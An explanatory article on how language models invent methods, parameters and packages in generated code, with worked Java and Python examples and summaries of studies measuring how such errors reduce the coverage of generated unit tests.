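# Invented methods and parameters in AI-written code, and how they limit the coverage of generated tests

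## Unit tests, coverage, and calls to things that do not exist

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes write code that otherwise looks correct but calls a method that a class or library does not have, or passes a real method a parameter it does not accept. Researchers usually call this a hallucination, though they disagree about how much else the word covers. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) uses it for "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed". A software test that contains such a call may never run, which leaves the part of the program it was meant to exercise untested.

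### A small class and two tests

A unit test is a short program that sets up objects, calls one piece of code and checks the result. The method being tested is called the focal method. In the Java class below, the focal method is `add`, which prices a parcel at 2 euros, or 5 euros if it weighs more than 1,000 grams, and keeps a running total.

```java
class Postage {
    private int total = 0;

    int add(int grams) {
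        int price = 2;
        if (grams > 1000) {
            price = 5;
        }
        total = total + price;
        return price;
    }

    int getTotal() { return total; }
}
```

Two tests are enough to try both prices:

```java
@Test
void lightParcel() {
    Postage p = new Postage();
    int price = p.add(200);
    assertEquals(2, price);
}

@Test
void heavyParcel() {
    Postage p = new Postage();
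    int price = p.add(1500);
    assertEquals(5, price);
}
```

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a test into three phases: Arrange, Act and Assert. Both tests here follow that order. The first line builds an object, the second calls the focal method, and the third is the assertion, which states the expected result and fails if the actual result differs.

The `if` in `add` has two outcomes, and each outcome is a branch. Line coverage is the share of lines that a set of tests executes, and branch coverage is the share of branches. `add` has five executable lines, not counting closing brackets.

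| Tests that run | Lines of `add` executed | Branches of `add` taken |
|---|---|---|
| `lightParcel` only | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| `heavyParcel` only | 5 of 5 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| both | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

The middle row shows why it is useful to count branches as well as lines. A test with a heavy parcel runs every line of the method, but no test covers the case where the condition is false.

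### One wrong call

Suppose a model writes `heavyParcel` and its second line is `p.addParcel(1500)`. The name is sensible, but the class has no such method. If the model instead writes `p.add(1500, true)`, with the second argument perhaps meant for express delivery, the method exists but accepts only a weight.

A Java compiler checks and translates the whole file before any of it runs. According to *Chapter 15. Expressions* in Oracle's Java language specification, the compiler first finds the class to search and then the matching method. Under a draft of these rules from OpenJDK, the open-source Java project, a compile-time error occurs if the search finds no potentially applicable method. Both versions of the bad call fail at this point, the first because no method has that name and the second because no `add` takes two arguments. `lightParcel` is correct, but it is in the same file, so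 it does not run either, and coverage of `add` falls from 100% to zero.

Researchers can recover some of the lost coverage. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation*, merged all the tests for a focal method into one class and compiled it. If the compiler reported errors, they deleted the test methods that the messages pointed to and tried again, until the class compiled or had no tests left. In the example, this procedure keeps `lightParcel` and gives coverage of 80% of lines and 50% of branches. The heavy side of the `if` stays uncovered because the only test that reached it contained the invented call. In their data, the most common fault among invalid tests was undefined names that fitted the context, followed by wrong argument types or counts. Yang and colleagues trace the second fault partly to overloading, the Java feature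 that lets several methods share a name and differ only in their parameters.

A narrower fix is to remove only the offending line. *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (2026) does this for libraries that process human language. Simple rules are first used to repair a reference to something that doesn't exist, and if they fail, a filter removes the line. That works if nothing later depends on the line. It would not work in `heavyParcel`, because the line with the call also defines `price`, which the assertion on the next line needs. The paper also found that classes with more invented lines per executed test tended to gain less coverage. The example fits this pattern, but a class that is hard to use could by itself cause both the invented lines and the smaller gain in coverage.

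Python, by contrast, looks up a method only when execution reaches the call. In a Python version of the two tests, `lightParcel` runs and passes, while `heavyParcel` builds its object and stops at the bad line. The invented method raises an `AttributeError`, Python's error for a name the object lacks. An invented parameter, such as `p.add(1500, express=True)`, raises a `TypeError`. Coverage is again 80% and 50%, this time without anyone deleting a test.

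In Python, the position of the bad call within the test also matters. If the test calls `p.add(1500)` correctly and then calls a non-existent `p.last_price()`, it still fails, but the heavy branch has already run and a coverage tool can count it. Shi and colleagues make the same point about assertions that state a wrong result, where the code run before the failure can still add to coverage. Two studies of the same tests can therefore report different coverage if one counts only tests that pass. An invented call in the shared set-up code, by contrast, stops every test in the class before its first line, because Python runs the `setUp` method immediately before each test method (*23.3.5 TestCase Objects*, official Python documentation).

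Some invented calls raise no error. According to the Python language reference, a named argument that matches no parameter raises a `TypeError` unless the function has a catch-all parameter for extra names. Many functions have one. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Delulu* when they built a collection of 1,951 code completions in seven languages, each pairing a correct version with one that contains a single invented element. They kept only inventions that provably caused an error, and just 22 of the 374 Python examples involve a parameter.

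Mocks, which are objects that replace real dependencies during a test, can also hide invented names. Suppose a test of a shop's checkout code replaces its `Postage` object with a mock. A plain Python mock creates any attribute a program tries to use, so a line that sets the mock to return 5 from `addParcel` runs without an error. The line has no effect on the checkout, which calls `add`. *unittest.mock*, Python's official guide to these objects, describes how to catch this mistake by giving the mock a real class as its specification. Using an invented name then raises an `AttributeError`, and a stricter option, autospec, also checks the arguments of each call. However, autospec may reject a real name, because it does not detect attributes that a class creates only while building an object.

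### What a coverage figure leaves out

Coverage measures which code ran, not whether a test checked the result. If the two `assertEquals` lines were deleted from the original example, both figures would stay at 100%, but the tests would detect only crashes.

For this reason some studies add a mutation score. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and runs the tests against each altered copy; the score is the share of faults that the tests detect. Take four such faults in `add`:

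- Raising the light price from 2 to 3 makes `lightParcel` fail.
- Raising the heavy price from 5 to 6 makes `heavyParcel` fail.
- Changing `>` to `>=` goes unnoticed, since neither test uses a parcel of exactly 1,000 grams.
- Subtracting the price from the total, instead of adding it, also goes unnoticed, since neither test reads the total.

The two tests reach full line and branch coverage but have a mutation score of only 50%. Without their assertions, that score would be zero. Shi and colleagues describe a weakness in mutation scores too. A planted fault may crash a test with an unexpected exception, and the tool then counts the fault as detected even though no assertion checked the behaviour.

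It is also impossible to tell from a low coverage figure alone what caused it. If `heavyParcel` called `add` correctly but with 900 grams, and expected a price of 2, the test would compile, run and pass, but it would only repeat what `lightParcel` did. Coverage would be 80% of lines and 50% of branches, the same as after the broken test was deleted. Correcting an invented name would not raise coverage in this case, because the test needs a different weight.

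Shi and colleagues studied the two problems separately in tests that four models, including GPT-5.4, wrote for Java functions. They first excluded tests that did not compile or run. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) also treats such tests as a key limit on LLM-based test generation. Where a parameter could be null, Java's value for a missing object, the remaining tests supplied null in only 34.8% of cases. For true-or-false parameters, they covered more than 93% of the values on average.

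### Why a model writes such a call fluently

Search-based test generation is an older technique that doesn't need a language model. A tool such as EvoSuite for Java builds tests from the methods a class actually has, mutates the calls and values, and keeps the variants that raise coverage. In a 2024 comparison by Yang and colleagues, EvoSuite's tests reached 78.91% line coverage and GPT-4's reached 40.43%. However, developers have long found EvoSuite's tests hard to read.

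A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one and appends it. This process does not, by itself, include checking a list of the methods that `Postage` has.

After the model writes `p.add`, an opening bracket would complete the real call. The fragment `Parcel` is also a likely continuation, because much published code contains names such as `addItem` and `addUser`. If the model picks `Parcel`, a bracket, the weight and a semicolon follow easily. The model can assemble the name `addParcel` from familiar parts even if it never appeared in training. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, a survey by Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), describes the underlying weakness in similar terms: models treat code as a series of tokens and rely on pattern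 matching, with little grasp of what the program means.

Random sampling is only part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues report that the risk of hallucination rises when developers set a model to choose more freely among likely tokens. But Miranda-Pena and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models invented the names of whole software packages even under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) add in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* that many evaluation schemes reward an answer over an admission of ignorance, and so favour models that guess. One of their examples of hallucination is `np.linear_regression(X, y)`, which calls a function that the numerical library NumPy does not have. The name is an easy guess because another popular Python library, scikit-learn, has a `LinearRegression`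 class.

Yang and colleagues had five open models write tests from a prompt containing the focal method and the rest of its class, then repeated the experiment without the class's other methods. The share of test classes that compiled fell for every model, by between 2.14 and 14.92 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to models inventing the methods they cannot see, since a test often needs several of them to set up its scenario. Coverage still rose for the most part, because the shorter prompt left room for a longer answer. The average number of tests increased from 3,654 to 5,434, which more than made up for the extra broken ones.

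An invented name that follows the local naming pattern is also hard to spot afterwards. `df.remove_nulls()`, an example from Erfanian and colleagues, looks natural to users of pandas, a Python library for working with tables, but the real method is `dropna`. They showed eight models the correct and invented versions of each completion separately and asked whether the code was right. The best, Claude 4.5 Opus, judged both versions correctly in 92.1% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 52.3%. These pairs are harder than everyday code because they had a model write inventions that were meant to be plausible, and they favoured examples that other models had already misjudged.

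The risk grows with the number of calls in a test. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each call right 98% of the time and that its mistakes are independent. A test with two calls then has a 96% chance of containing no inventions, and a test with twenty calls has a 67% chance. Real mistakes cluster around unfamiliar names, so no project will match these figures, but a branch that takes twenty calls to reach still gives the model many more chances to make a mistake than `add` does.

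## Which calls models invent: studies that sorted the errors by hand

`addParcel` is a made-up example. Several research teams have read generated code and sorted the mistakes by hand to find out which calls models get wrong. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for functions that had to fit into existing projects. An earlier analysis cited in the paper found that more than 70% of functions in popular open-source projects depend on code elsewhere, so such functions are the normal case.

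### A count from real projects

The researchers used the 230 Python tasks of CoderEval, a set of programming problems drawn from real code repositories. Each task describes one missing function and comes with the developers' own version and some tests. Six models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, CodeGen, PanGu-α, DeepSeekCoder, CodeLlama and StarCoder2) each wrote ten answers to every task, 13,800 in all. Two of the researchers started with a tenth of the tasks, ran each answer in its project, compared it with the developers' version and drew up a list of categories. Three experienced Python programmers then labelled the remaining answers and could propose new categories.

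They ended up with eight types of conflict in three groups. One type concerns APIs, which are the functions, methods and parameters through which a program uses a library or another part of a project.

| What the generated code conflicts with | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Task: what the function should do | 36.66% |
| Task: security, speed or style | 6.86% |
| General knowledge: the subject area, such as a file format | 8.82% |
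| General knowledge: the purpose of a library | 2.68% |
| General knowledge: the use of an API | 20.41% |
| Project: software versions and environment | 0.94% |
| Project: its own functions, attributes and variables | 11.26% |
| Project: data files, settings and connections | 12.36% |

The 20.41% for APIs is a share of all the hallucinations, not of all the answers. Besides invented calls, Zhang and colleagues counted badly handled exceptions and missing safety checks in this row, such as failing to check that a file exists before opening it. They put invented calls to a project's own functions in the 11.26% row. The study has no separate figure for invented methods and parameters.

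It does have clear examples of both. One task asked for a function that turns text such as "3 weeks" into a `timedelta`, Python's object for a length of time. CodeGen used the right class but wrote `datetime.timedelta(year=1)`, and `timedelta` has no `year` parameter. The developers' version converts a year into 365 days. In another task, PanGu-α called `generate_default_schema()`, but the project's function is named `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`.

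These shares are out of date. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best of the six models, solved 10.4% of the tasks on its first attempt when given only a function's signature and description. None of the others solved more than 3.04%. Adding ten similar pieces of code from the same repository raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 12.61%. Models with such high failure rates make every kind of mistake, and a stronger model may make them in different proportions.

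### Six forms of wrong call

Later studies use different labels, but the wrong calls they describe take six main forms. In the Python examples below, `p` is a new instance of the parcel-pricing class `Postage`.

- An invented method: `Postage` has `add`, but no `addParcel`.

  ```python
  p = Postage()
  p.addParcel(1500)
  ```

- A real method on the wrong object: `getTotal` belongs to `Postage`, but `price` is a plain number.

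  ```python
  price = p.add(1500)
  price.getTotal()
  ```

- An invented parameter: `timedelta` accepts `days` and `weeks`, but not `year`.

  ```python
  from datetime import timedelta
  length = timedelta(year=1)
  ```

- The wrong number or type of arguments: `add` takes a single number.

  ```python
  p.add(1500, 200)
  p.add("1500 grams")
  ```

- A misused return value: the second call returns 5, the price of that parcel, and not the running total of 7.

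  ```python
  p.add(200)
  assert p.add(1500) == 7
  ```

- An invented import or package: the torchtext library is real but has no `secure_tokenizers` module, an example from Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*.

  ```python
  from torchtext import secure_tokenizers
  words = secure_tokenizers.split("one parcel")
  ```

The misused return value reduces coverage the least. Nothing in that test is invented, so it runs, covers both branches of `add` and fails only at the assertion. In Java, equivalents of the other five would stop the whole test file from compiling. Undefined variables, which Erfanian and colleagues classify separately, have the same effect but are not calls.

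Invented packages are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for someone to install it, an attack known as slopsquatting. *HFuzzer* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with automatically generated coding tasks and found 46 different invented packages in GPT-4o's recommendations. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models requests that named non-existent packages and features. Models with up to 7 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training) went along with 88% of these requests, and those with 80 billion or more still went along with 61%. Both rates come from requests designed to trap the models, so they are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary requests.

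### Method names and arguments

Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, looked at method names and arguments separately. They took 3,000 different library calls in Python and 3,000 in Java from public code on GitHub. In one exercise, the model filled in a hidden method name from the surrounding code. In the other, it was given the name and wrote the arguments. StarCoder, Qwen2.5-Coder and the commercial assistant GitHub Copilot produced 36,000 completions in total.

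A completion counted as correct if it matched what the developer had written. Two of the authors examined the mismatches, looking up the libraries' documentation where necessary. The study reports 3,209 misuses of methods and 3,492 of parameters, under four labels:

- Hallucination: the method or parameter does not exist.
- Intent misuse: the method exists but does a different job. In one case the code needed the length of a vector, and the model chose a function that returns the absolute value of each number in it.
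- Missing item: the call leaves out something it needs. One Android call lacked a required second argument.
- Redundancy: the code contains an unnecessary call or argument, such as initialising a library that has already initialised itself.

Hallucination was the most common misuse in ten of the twelve combinations of three models, two languages and two exercises. In the other two, Python arguments written by Copilot and by Qwen2.5-Coder, missing arguments were slightly more common. Python functions often have many optional arguments, which makes it harder to infer the right list from a short piece of code.

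Hallucinations made up between 23.0% and 43.3% of the mismatches, depending on the combination, but a much lower share of all completions. Qwen2.5-Coder matched the developer on 85.4% of Python method names, and 29.4% of its mismatches were hallucinations, so it hallucinated about 4% of all the Python method names it wrote. The same calculation gives 24% for StarCoder's Java arguments, the highest of the twelve combinations.

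Even these figures probably include some calls that were not invented. Zhuo and colleagues define a hallucinated method or parameter as one that does not exist "or is not required for the task". One of their examples of a hallucinated parameter is a wrong resource name passed to a real method, which is a wrong value rather than an invented parameter.

### Names that exist, but on another class

Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) found labels such as "API conflicts" too broad for automatic checking, so in *Hallucination Inspector* they sorted errors by the information a checker needs to find them. A checker can find an atomic hallucination, such as an invented class or constant, with just a list of the library's real names. A scope-bound hallucination is tied to an object's type. The method called may not exist anywhere, or it may belong to a different class, so the checker has to work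 out the type of the object it is called on.

One of their examples contains both. Older Android programs specify the kind of sound a media player will play by passing a number to `setAudioStreamType`. The newer method needs an `AudioAttributes` object, which the program creates with a helper called a builder. A model asked to update the code called `setStreamType` on the builder, although that method belongs to an older class. It also used a constant, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, that does not exist.

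The researchers gave two open-weight models 51 updates of this kind. They named the new method in each request, so the models only had to write the code around it.

| | Qwen2.5 | Codestral |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid updates, out of 51 | 32 | 36 |
| Updates with at least one hallucination | 26 | 21 |
| Atomic hallucinations | 15 | 12 |
| Scope-bound hallucinations | 28 | 25 |

About two-thirds of the hallucinations were scope-bound. The sample is small and comes only from Android, but the result matters for testing because tests use much the same kind of code in the set-up for hard-to-reach branches.

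Such errors are hard to detect by measuring a program's similarity to a correct solution. On CodeBLEU, a common measure of code similarity, Qwen2.5's updates with hallucinations had a median score of 0.844, compared with 0.827 for those without. A single wrong name barely changes the score, even if it stops the program from compiling.

The Hallucination Inspector, the tool that gives the paper its name, works from the official documentation instead. It finds the type of the first object in a chain of calls, checks that this type has the next method, and then repeats the check on the type that the method returns. The tool raised no false alarms and found 73% of the hallucinated cases from Qwen2.5 and 90% of those from Codestral. Most of the cases it missed involved wrong argument types or a real method name with the wrong parameters. When Tileria and colleagues used the language model GPT-5-mini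 for the same task, half of the hallucinations it reported in Codestral's code were false alarms.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about which of these errors deserve the name, and the choice can change a reported rate almost tenfold.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues take a strict view of what counts as invention. They include imagined functions and arguments, invented packages, data types that a library does not accept, and conflicts with context the user provided. They leave out syntax errors, which they liken to grammatical mistakes in ordinary language. Gao and colleagues likewise count an error only if the code relies on something fabricated or unsupported by its context.

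Dasu and colleagues propose testing borderline cases by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. A sorting function that stops one item too early is an ordinary error, because the method is real and only a boundary needs correcting. Debugging cannot make `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` exist, so importing it is a hallucination.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, count more than invented names as hallucinations but exclude errors of syntax and reasoning. They read 3,120 generated programs and looked for code that plainly contradicted the task, the surrounding code or general knowledge. One task defined a number sequence and stated that `tri(1)` is 3. They counted a program that set it to 1 as a hallucination because it contradicted the task. Another program, also wrong, followed the definition but tried to read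 a number it had not yet calculated, and they classed this as a reasoning error. They also point out that some hallucinations, such as a useless extra statement, leave the result correct.

At the other end, *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) counts any code that fails to solve its task as a hallucination. It aims to predict whether a program is correct before anyone runs it, so the cause of a failure matters little. About 78% of the incorrect programs in the study had logic errors, most of which a strict definition would exclude. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes an earlier group of studies that also define hallucinations by what happens when the code runs.

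Results from Miranda-Pena and colleagues show how much depends on the definition. They ran three small open models on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems that use seven Python libraries. The first two columns below are derived from their published rates of correct and executable answers.

| Model | Fails the task | Does not run | Uses a non-existent feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 94.1% | 52.8% | 10.4% |
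| Granite 3B | 91.1% | 66.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.8% | 29.9% | 6.7% |

Qwen3 8B hallucinated in 65.8% of its answers by the broad definition and in 6.7% by the strict one. The definition also changes how models compare. Granite's programs stopped with an error much more often than Gemma's, but the two models used non-existent features equally often.

The last column is an estimate because it counts programs that stopped with one of four Python errors, including `TypeError`, which an ordinary bug can also cause. The researchers read 200 such cases from each of three problem sets. Unclear tasks explained more than a third of the apparent hallucinations in two of the sets, but only 1.1% in DS-1000, where the task descriptions are longer.

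According to the paper's abstract, 8.1–40% of responses contain non-existent library features. However, 8.1% is also the paper's figure for the share of GPT-4's errors on DS-1000 that involve such features, and the share of all responses would be lower.

For test coverage, the strict definition is more useful, because it picks out errors that a list of real methods and parameters could prevent.

### Tests written by newer models

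Most of the models in these studies are small or old. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied three stronger ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, on 832 real bugs from Java projects. In one part of the study, each model saw the faulty functions and the existing tests that exposed the bug, but could not search the rest of the project or run anything. It then wrote a fix and one or more new tests, each of which had to fail on the faulty program and pass on the developers' repaired version.

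The researchers read a random sample of these tests and sorted the faulty ones by cause:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests read | 92 | 90 | 87 | 269 |
| Tests labelled as hallucinations | 72 | 62 | 51 | 185 |
| Non-existent name | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Any of six kinds of compilation error, including non-existent names | 17 | 23 | 24 | 64 |
| Passes on both the faulty and the repaired program | 34 | 12 | 10 | 56 |

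Non-existent names appeared in 13 of the 269 tests, or about 5%. The models' counts of 4, 4 and 5 are too close to rank them. Cai and colleagues use the word hallucination broadly, for any test that misses the bug or conflicts with the developers' fix. By that definition, the rate is 69%.

Invented names were not the main reason that tests failed to compile. In 22 cases, the test used a real name but lacked the import or dependency the compiler needed to find it. Other tests repeated a declaration already in the file, or used features that the project's version of the testing framework did not support.

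The models invented names more often in their fixes than in their tests. Of the 812 fixes that the researchers read across the whole study, 65 (8%) referred to something that did not exist. In many of these cases, the developers' own repair relied on a new variable or helper method outside the functions the model could see. For one bug, the developers had added a variable named `removeGlobals`, and the model's fix used `removeGlobal`, which the project did not have. The model may have invented names less often in tests because it had working tests from the same project to copy from.

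These figures cannot show whether models have improved since 2024, because Zhang and colleagues used a different language and task and reported shares of hallucinations. They do show that a test can fail to expose a bug even if it contains no invented names. Of the 56 tests that passed on both versions of the program, 7 never reached the faulty code and 46 left out a condition needed to trigger the bug. For instance, one bug appeared only when a method compared an object with itself, but the new test made only real calls and tried only comparisons involving null.

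## Rare cloud APIs: why errors cluster where training data is thin

The invented name `removeGlobal` was a wrong guess about one part of one Java project. Models make fewer such errors with functions that many public programs call. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference with CloudAPIBench, a benchmark of 622 short Python tasks that each need one function from Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft's Azure cloud platform.

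### How the benchmark works

The researchers took the functions' names and arguments from official sources and counted how often each name occurred in the AWS and Azure files of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They called a function rare if its name occurred at most 10 times, medium if 11 to 100 times, and frequent if more than 100 times. Each group includes functions with few required arguments and functions with many, so the rare functions are not simply the complicated ones.

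The language model Claude 3 Sonnet turned each function's official description into a short comment, and the researchers wrote an unfinished program around it. One task, slightly shortened, reads:

```python
client = boto3.client("iam")
# Add a user to an IAM group
client.
```

The right continuation is `add_user_to_group`, with the names of the group and the user. To judge an answer, Jain and colleagues made a stub of each real function, which is an empty function with the same name and parameters. They then tried the model's call on the stub. For this task, it would look like this:

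```python
def add_user_to_group(*, GroupName, UserName):
    pass
```

Python accepts the call only if it supplies both arguments and no others. Nothing reaches AWS, so a call that names a non-existent group still counts as valid.

### Frequent and rare functions

The researchers tested twelve models. These are the results for six of them:

| Valid calls | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
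| StarCoder2-3B | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.80% | 52.67% | 12.36% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 87.80% | 69.33% | 32.21% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |

GPT-4o beat StarCoder2-3B by 9 percentage points on frequent functions and by 27 on rare ones, but it still got most of the rare ones wrong. GPT-4o solved 90.2% of HumanEval, a well-known set of self-contained programming exercises, so general programming skill did not make up for thin training data.

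The frequency counts are approximate. The Stack v2 is StarCoder2's training data but only a proxy for the other models' training data. Rare functions may also have longer names, which are easier to get wrong.

Jain and colleagues sorted the invalid calls into three types. The percentages below are shares of GPT-4o's invalid calls to rare functions, and the examples come from CodeGemma-7B.

- **A non-existent API (53%).** The model called `get_latest_upgrade_details`, but the real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.
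- **The right API with invalid arguments (34%).** The model passed `LifecycleHookToken` to `complete_lifecycle_action`, which does not accept it. The name resembles a real argument, `LifecycleHookName`. This function is a frequent one, so popularity does not rule out such errors.
- **The wrong existing API (13%).** The model called `get_application_health` where the task needed `get_deployed_application_health`.

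GPT-4o therefore invented a function name in about a third of all the rare tasks.

### What documentation adds, and when it does harm

Programmers look up functions they don't know, so the researchers gave models a similar way to look them up. A model first completes the call without documentation. The name it writes becomes a search query, and the model then tries again with the retrieved documentation at the top of its prompt.

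To find out which part of the documentation matters, they always gave StarCoder2-3B the right page and varied how much of it they included:

| Added to the prompt | Average tokens added | Valid calls, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
| Name | 36 | 52.73% |
| Name and description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.82% |
| Name, description and list of arguments | 95 | 87.14% |
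| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75% |

On CloudAPIBench, the list of required and optional arguments accounted for most of the improvement from documentation. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that example code helped more than parameter lists. In that study, documentation improved models' results on four less common Python libraries by 83–220%. The rankings probably differ because the 2025 study's tasks required a particular output, whereas CloudAPIBench checks only the form of the call. In most of the 2025 experiments, the documentation also included the example from which the task was built.

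A real search sometimes returns the wrong page. Jain and colleagues simulated this by supplying one page per task and making sure that it was the right one only half the time. All five models they tested this way improved on rare functions, by 9 to 34 percentage points, but lost 18 to 39 points on frequent ones. GPT-4o lost the most:

| GPT-4o, valid calls | Frequent | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
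| No documentation | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 66.40% |
| Documentation every time | 54.63% | 53.33% | 47.94% | 51.45% |
| Documentation only when needed | 94.15% | 82.00% | 55.43% | 74.60% |

When GPT-4o was always given documentation, it scored close to 50% in all three groups, which is also how often it received the right page. It seems to have followed whatever page it was given, even for functions it could call correctly without help. StarCoder2-3B needed a search that was right more than 80% of the time to match its unaided score on frequent functions.

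The last row of the table shows the researchers' remedy, which they call DAG++. It works as follows:

1. The model completes the call without documentation.
2. The system looks up the function name in an index of real AWS and Azure functions. If the name is missing, it fetches documentation.
3. If the name exists, the system checks the probability that the model gave to each token of the name. If the lowest is below 0.8, it also fetches documentation.
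4. If the system has fetched documentation, the model writes the call again. Otherwise the first answer stands.

The system uses the lowest token probability because one uncertain token can make the whole name wrong. A model may give high probabilities to `get` and `health` but a low one to the word between them.

In the earlier examples, `get_latest_upgrade_details` would fail the index check. `get_application_health` would pass because the function exists, so only a low probability could reveal the mistake. Both checks could miss `LifecycleHookToken`, since neither covers arguments.

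GPT-4o received documentation for 3.4% of frequent functions and 50.6% of rare ones. It did better on rare functions than when it received documentation every time, probably because misleading pages no longer led it to change correct first answers. All five models improved overall, by 7 to 16 points, although DeepSeekCoder-33B lost 3 points on frequent functions. The extra round of writing takes time, and the 0.8 threshold comes from trials with StarCoder2-3B on the same benchmark, so other code may need a different value.

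### From rare functions to private projects

A private project's own methods are like the rarest cloud functions, because they may be absent from a model's training data. CloudAPIBench contains only public functions, so this comparison is an inference. If it is correct, invented calls in tests should be most common in set-up code that uses other classes, because the model is often given only the method under test and its class.

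*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers tested four small models on 100 calls to outside libraries and 100 calls to a project's own functions, all taken from an internal Huawei project. On average, the models hallucinated in 12.75% of the library calls and 85.25% of the project calls. These rates include misuse of real functions as well as invented ones. Even when the prompt listed valid functions, the rate for project calls was about 44%. The models were versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder with at most 13 billion weights, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

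Newly released libraries offer another test, because a model trained before their release cannot have learned them. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks for two libraries introduced in 2024 and supplied the signature and description of every function each task needed. For one library, numba-cuda, this information raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate only from 29.95% to 39.04%. A smaller model had the signature `where(cond, a, b)` in its prompt but called the function with one argument.

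This gain is much smaller than StarCoder2-3B's gain with the right documentation, but the tasks are harder. CloudAPIBench requires one valid call, while these programs must also combine several functions and produce the right result. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for libraries whose functions had changed. Structured documentation improved results more than larger models or reasoning prompts did. But in 42.1% of the cases where models failed to adopt an updated function, they left out the function that the prompt specified.

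### Code seen and unseen in training

Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, found that models did almost no better on code that was in their training data than on newer code, although they should if familiarity matters there too. They asked seven models, including GPT-5, to write 200 Python classes from an older public collection and 200 from projects created after March 2025. The models passed about 25–34% of the tests on both sets, with a negligible difference between the sets for every model.

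This result is evidence against a simple link between exposure and success, but it doesn't contradict CloudAPIBench. Rahman and colleagues could not confirm that the older classes were in any model's training data, and the collection stores separate functions rather than whole classes. A class from a single project may also appear in training only a few times, which would make it rare by CloudAPIBench's standard. If the project is obscure, the class might be almost as unfamiliar to a model as one from a private project.

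Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, did find a gap when they looked at tests. Their benchmark, ULT, contains 3,909 Python functions from The Stack v2 for which they found no tests in that collection. A larger set, PLT, adds 14,260 functions whose tests do appear there. Every function has a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10, which means at least ten independent paths through the code. Twelve open models wrote five tests for each function:

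| Average coverage | ULT: no public tests found | PLT: includes functions with public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 45.10% | 55.13% |
| Branches | 30.22% | 40.07% |

The gap remained when the researchers compared functions of similar complexity. They conclude that models partly remember published tests. Branch coverage correlated with a model's general coding ability at 0.77 on ULT but only 0.22 on PLT, as one would expect if memory were helping weaker models. However, functions with published tests may simply be easier to test. The share of correct tests on ULT is less certain than the coverage, because the paper reports 12.57% in its results and 41.32% in its abstract.

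ULT is only indirect evidence about private methods. The functions come from a public training collection, so only their tests are likely to be new to the models. Huang and colleagues also removed functions that depend on other code in their project, which left the models few opportunities to invent a project's methods. Their results show that tests for unfamiliar code can have lower coverage even when the code needs few project-specific calls.

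### What newer models do

CloudAPIBench's figures all come from models available by mid-2024. Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) report more recent measurements in *XREPOTEST*, but they did not sort calls by frequency. They asked models to write tests for 3,642 functions in real projects and ran the tests inside those projects. The table shows the share of attempts that failed because of a hallucinated API, averaged over Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight GPT-OSS.

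| Language | Prompt with focal method and class signature | Prompt with the whole source file |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 48.05% | 36.09% |
| Julia | 47.90% | 50.10% |
| Ruby | 42.17% | 41.88% |
| PHP | 35.55% | 40.61% |
| Go | 18.89% | 14.35% |

Hallucinated APIs were the most common cause of failure in every language except Go. In Rust, Ruby and PHP, more than 70% of the hallucinated APIs were non-existent packages. In Go, most were non-existent functions or fields. One of GPT-5.2's Go tests read a field called `Occurrences`, but the real field was `occurrences`. Go names are case-sensitive, so the test did not compile.

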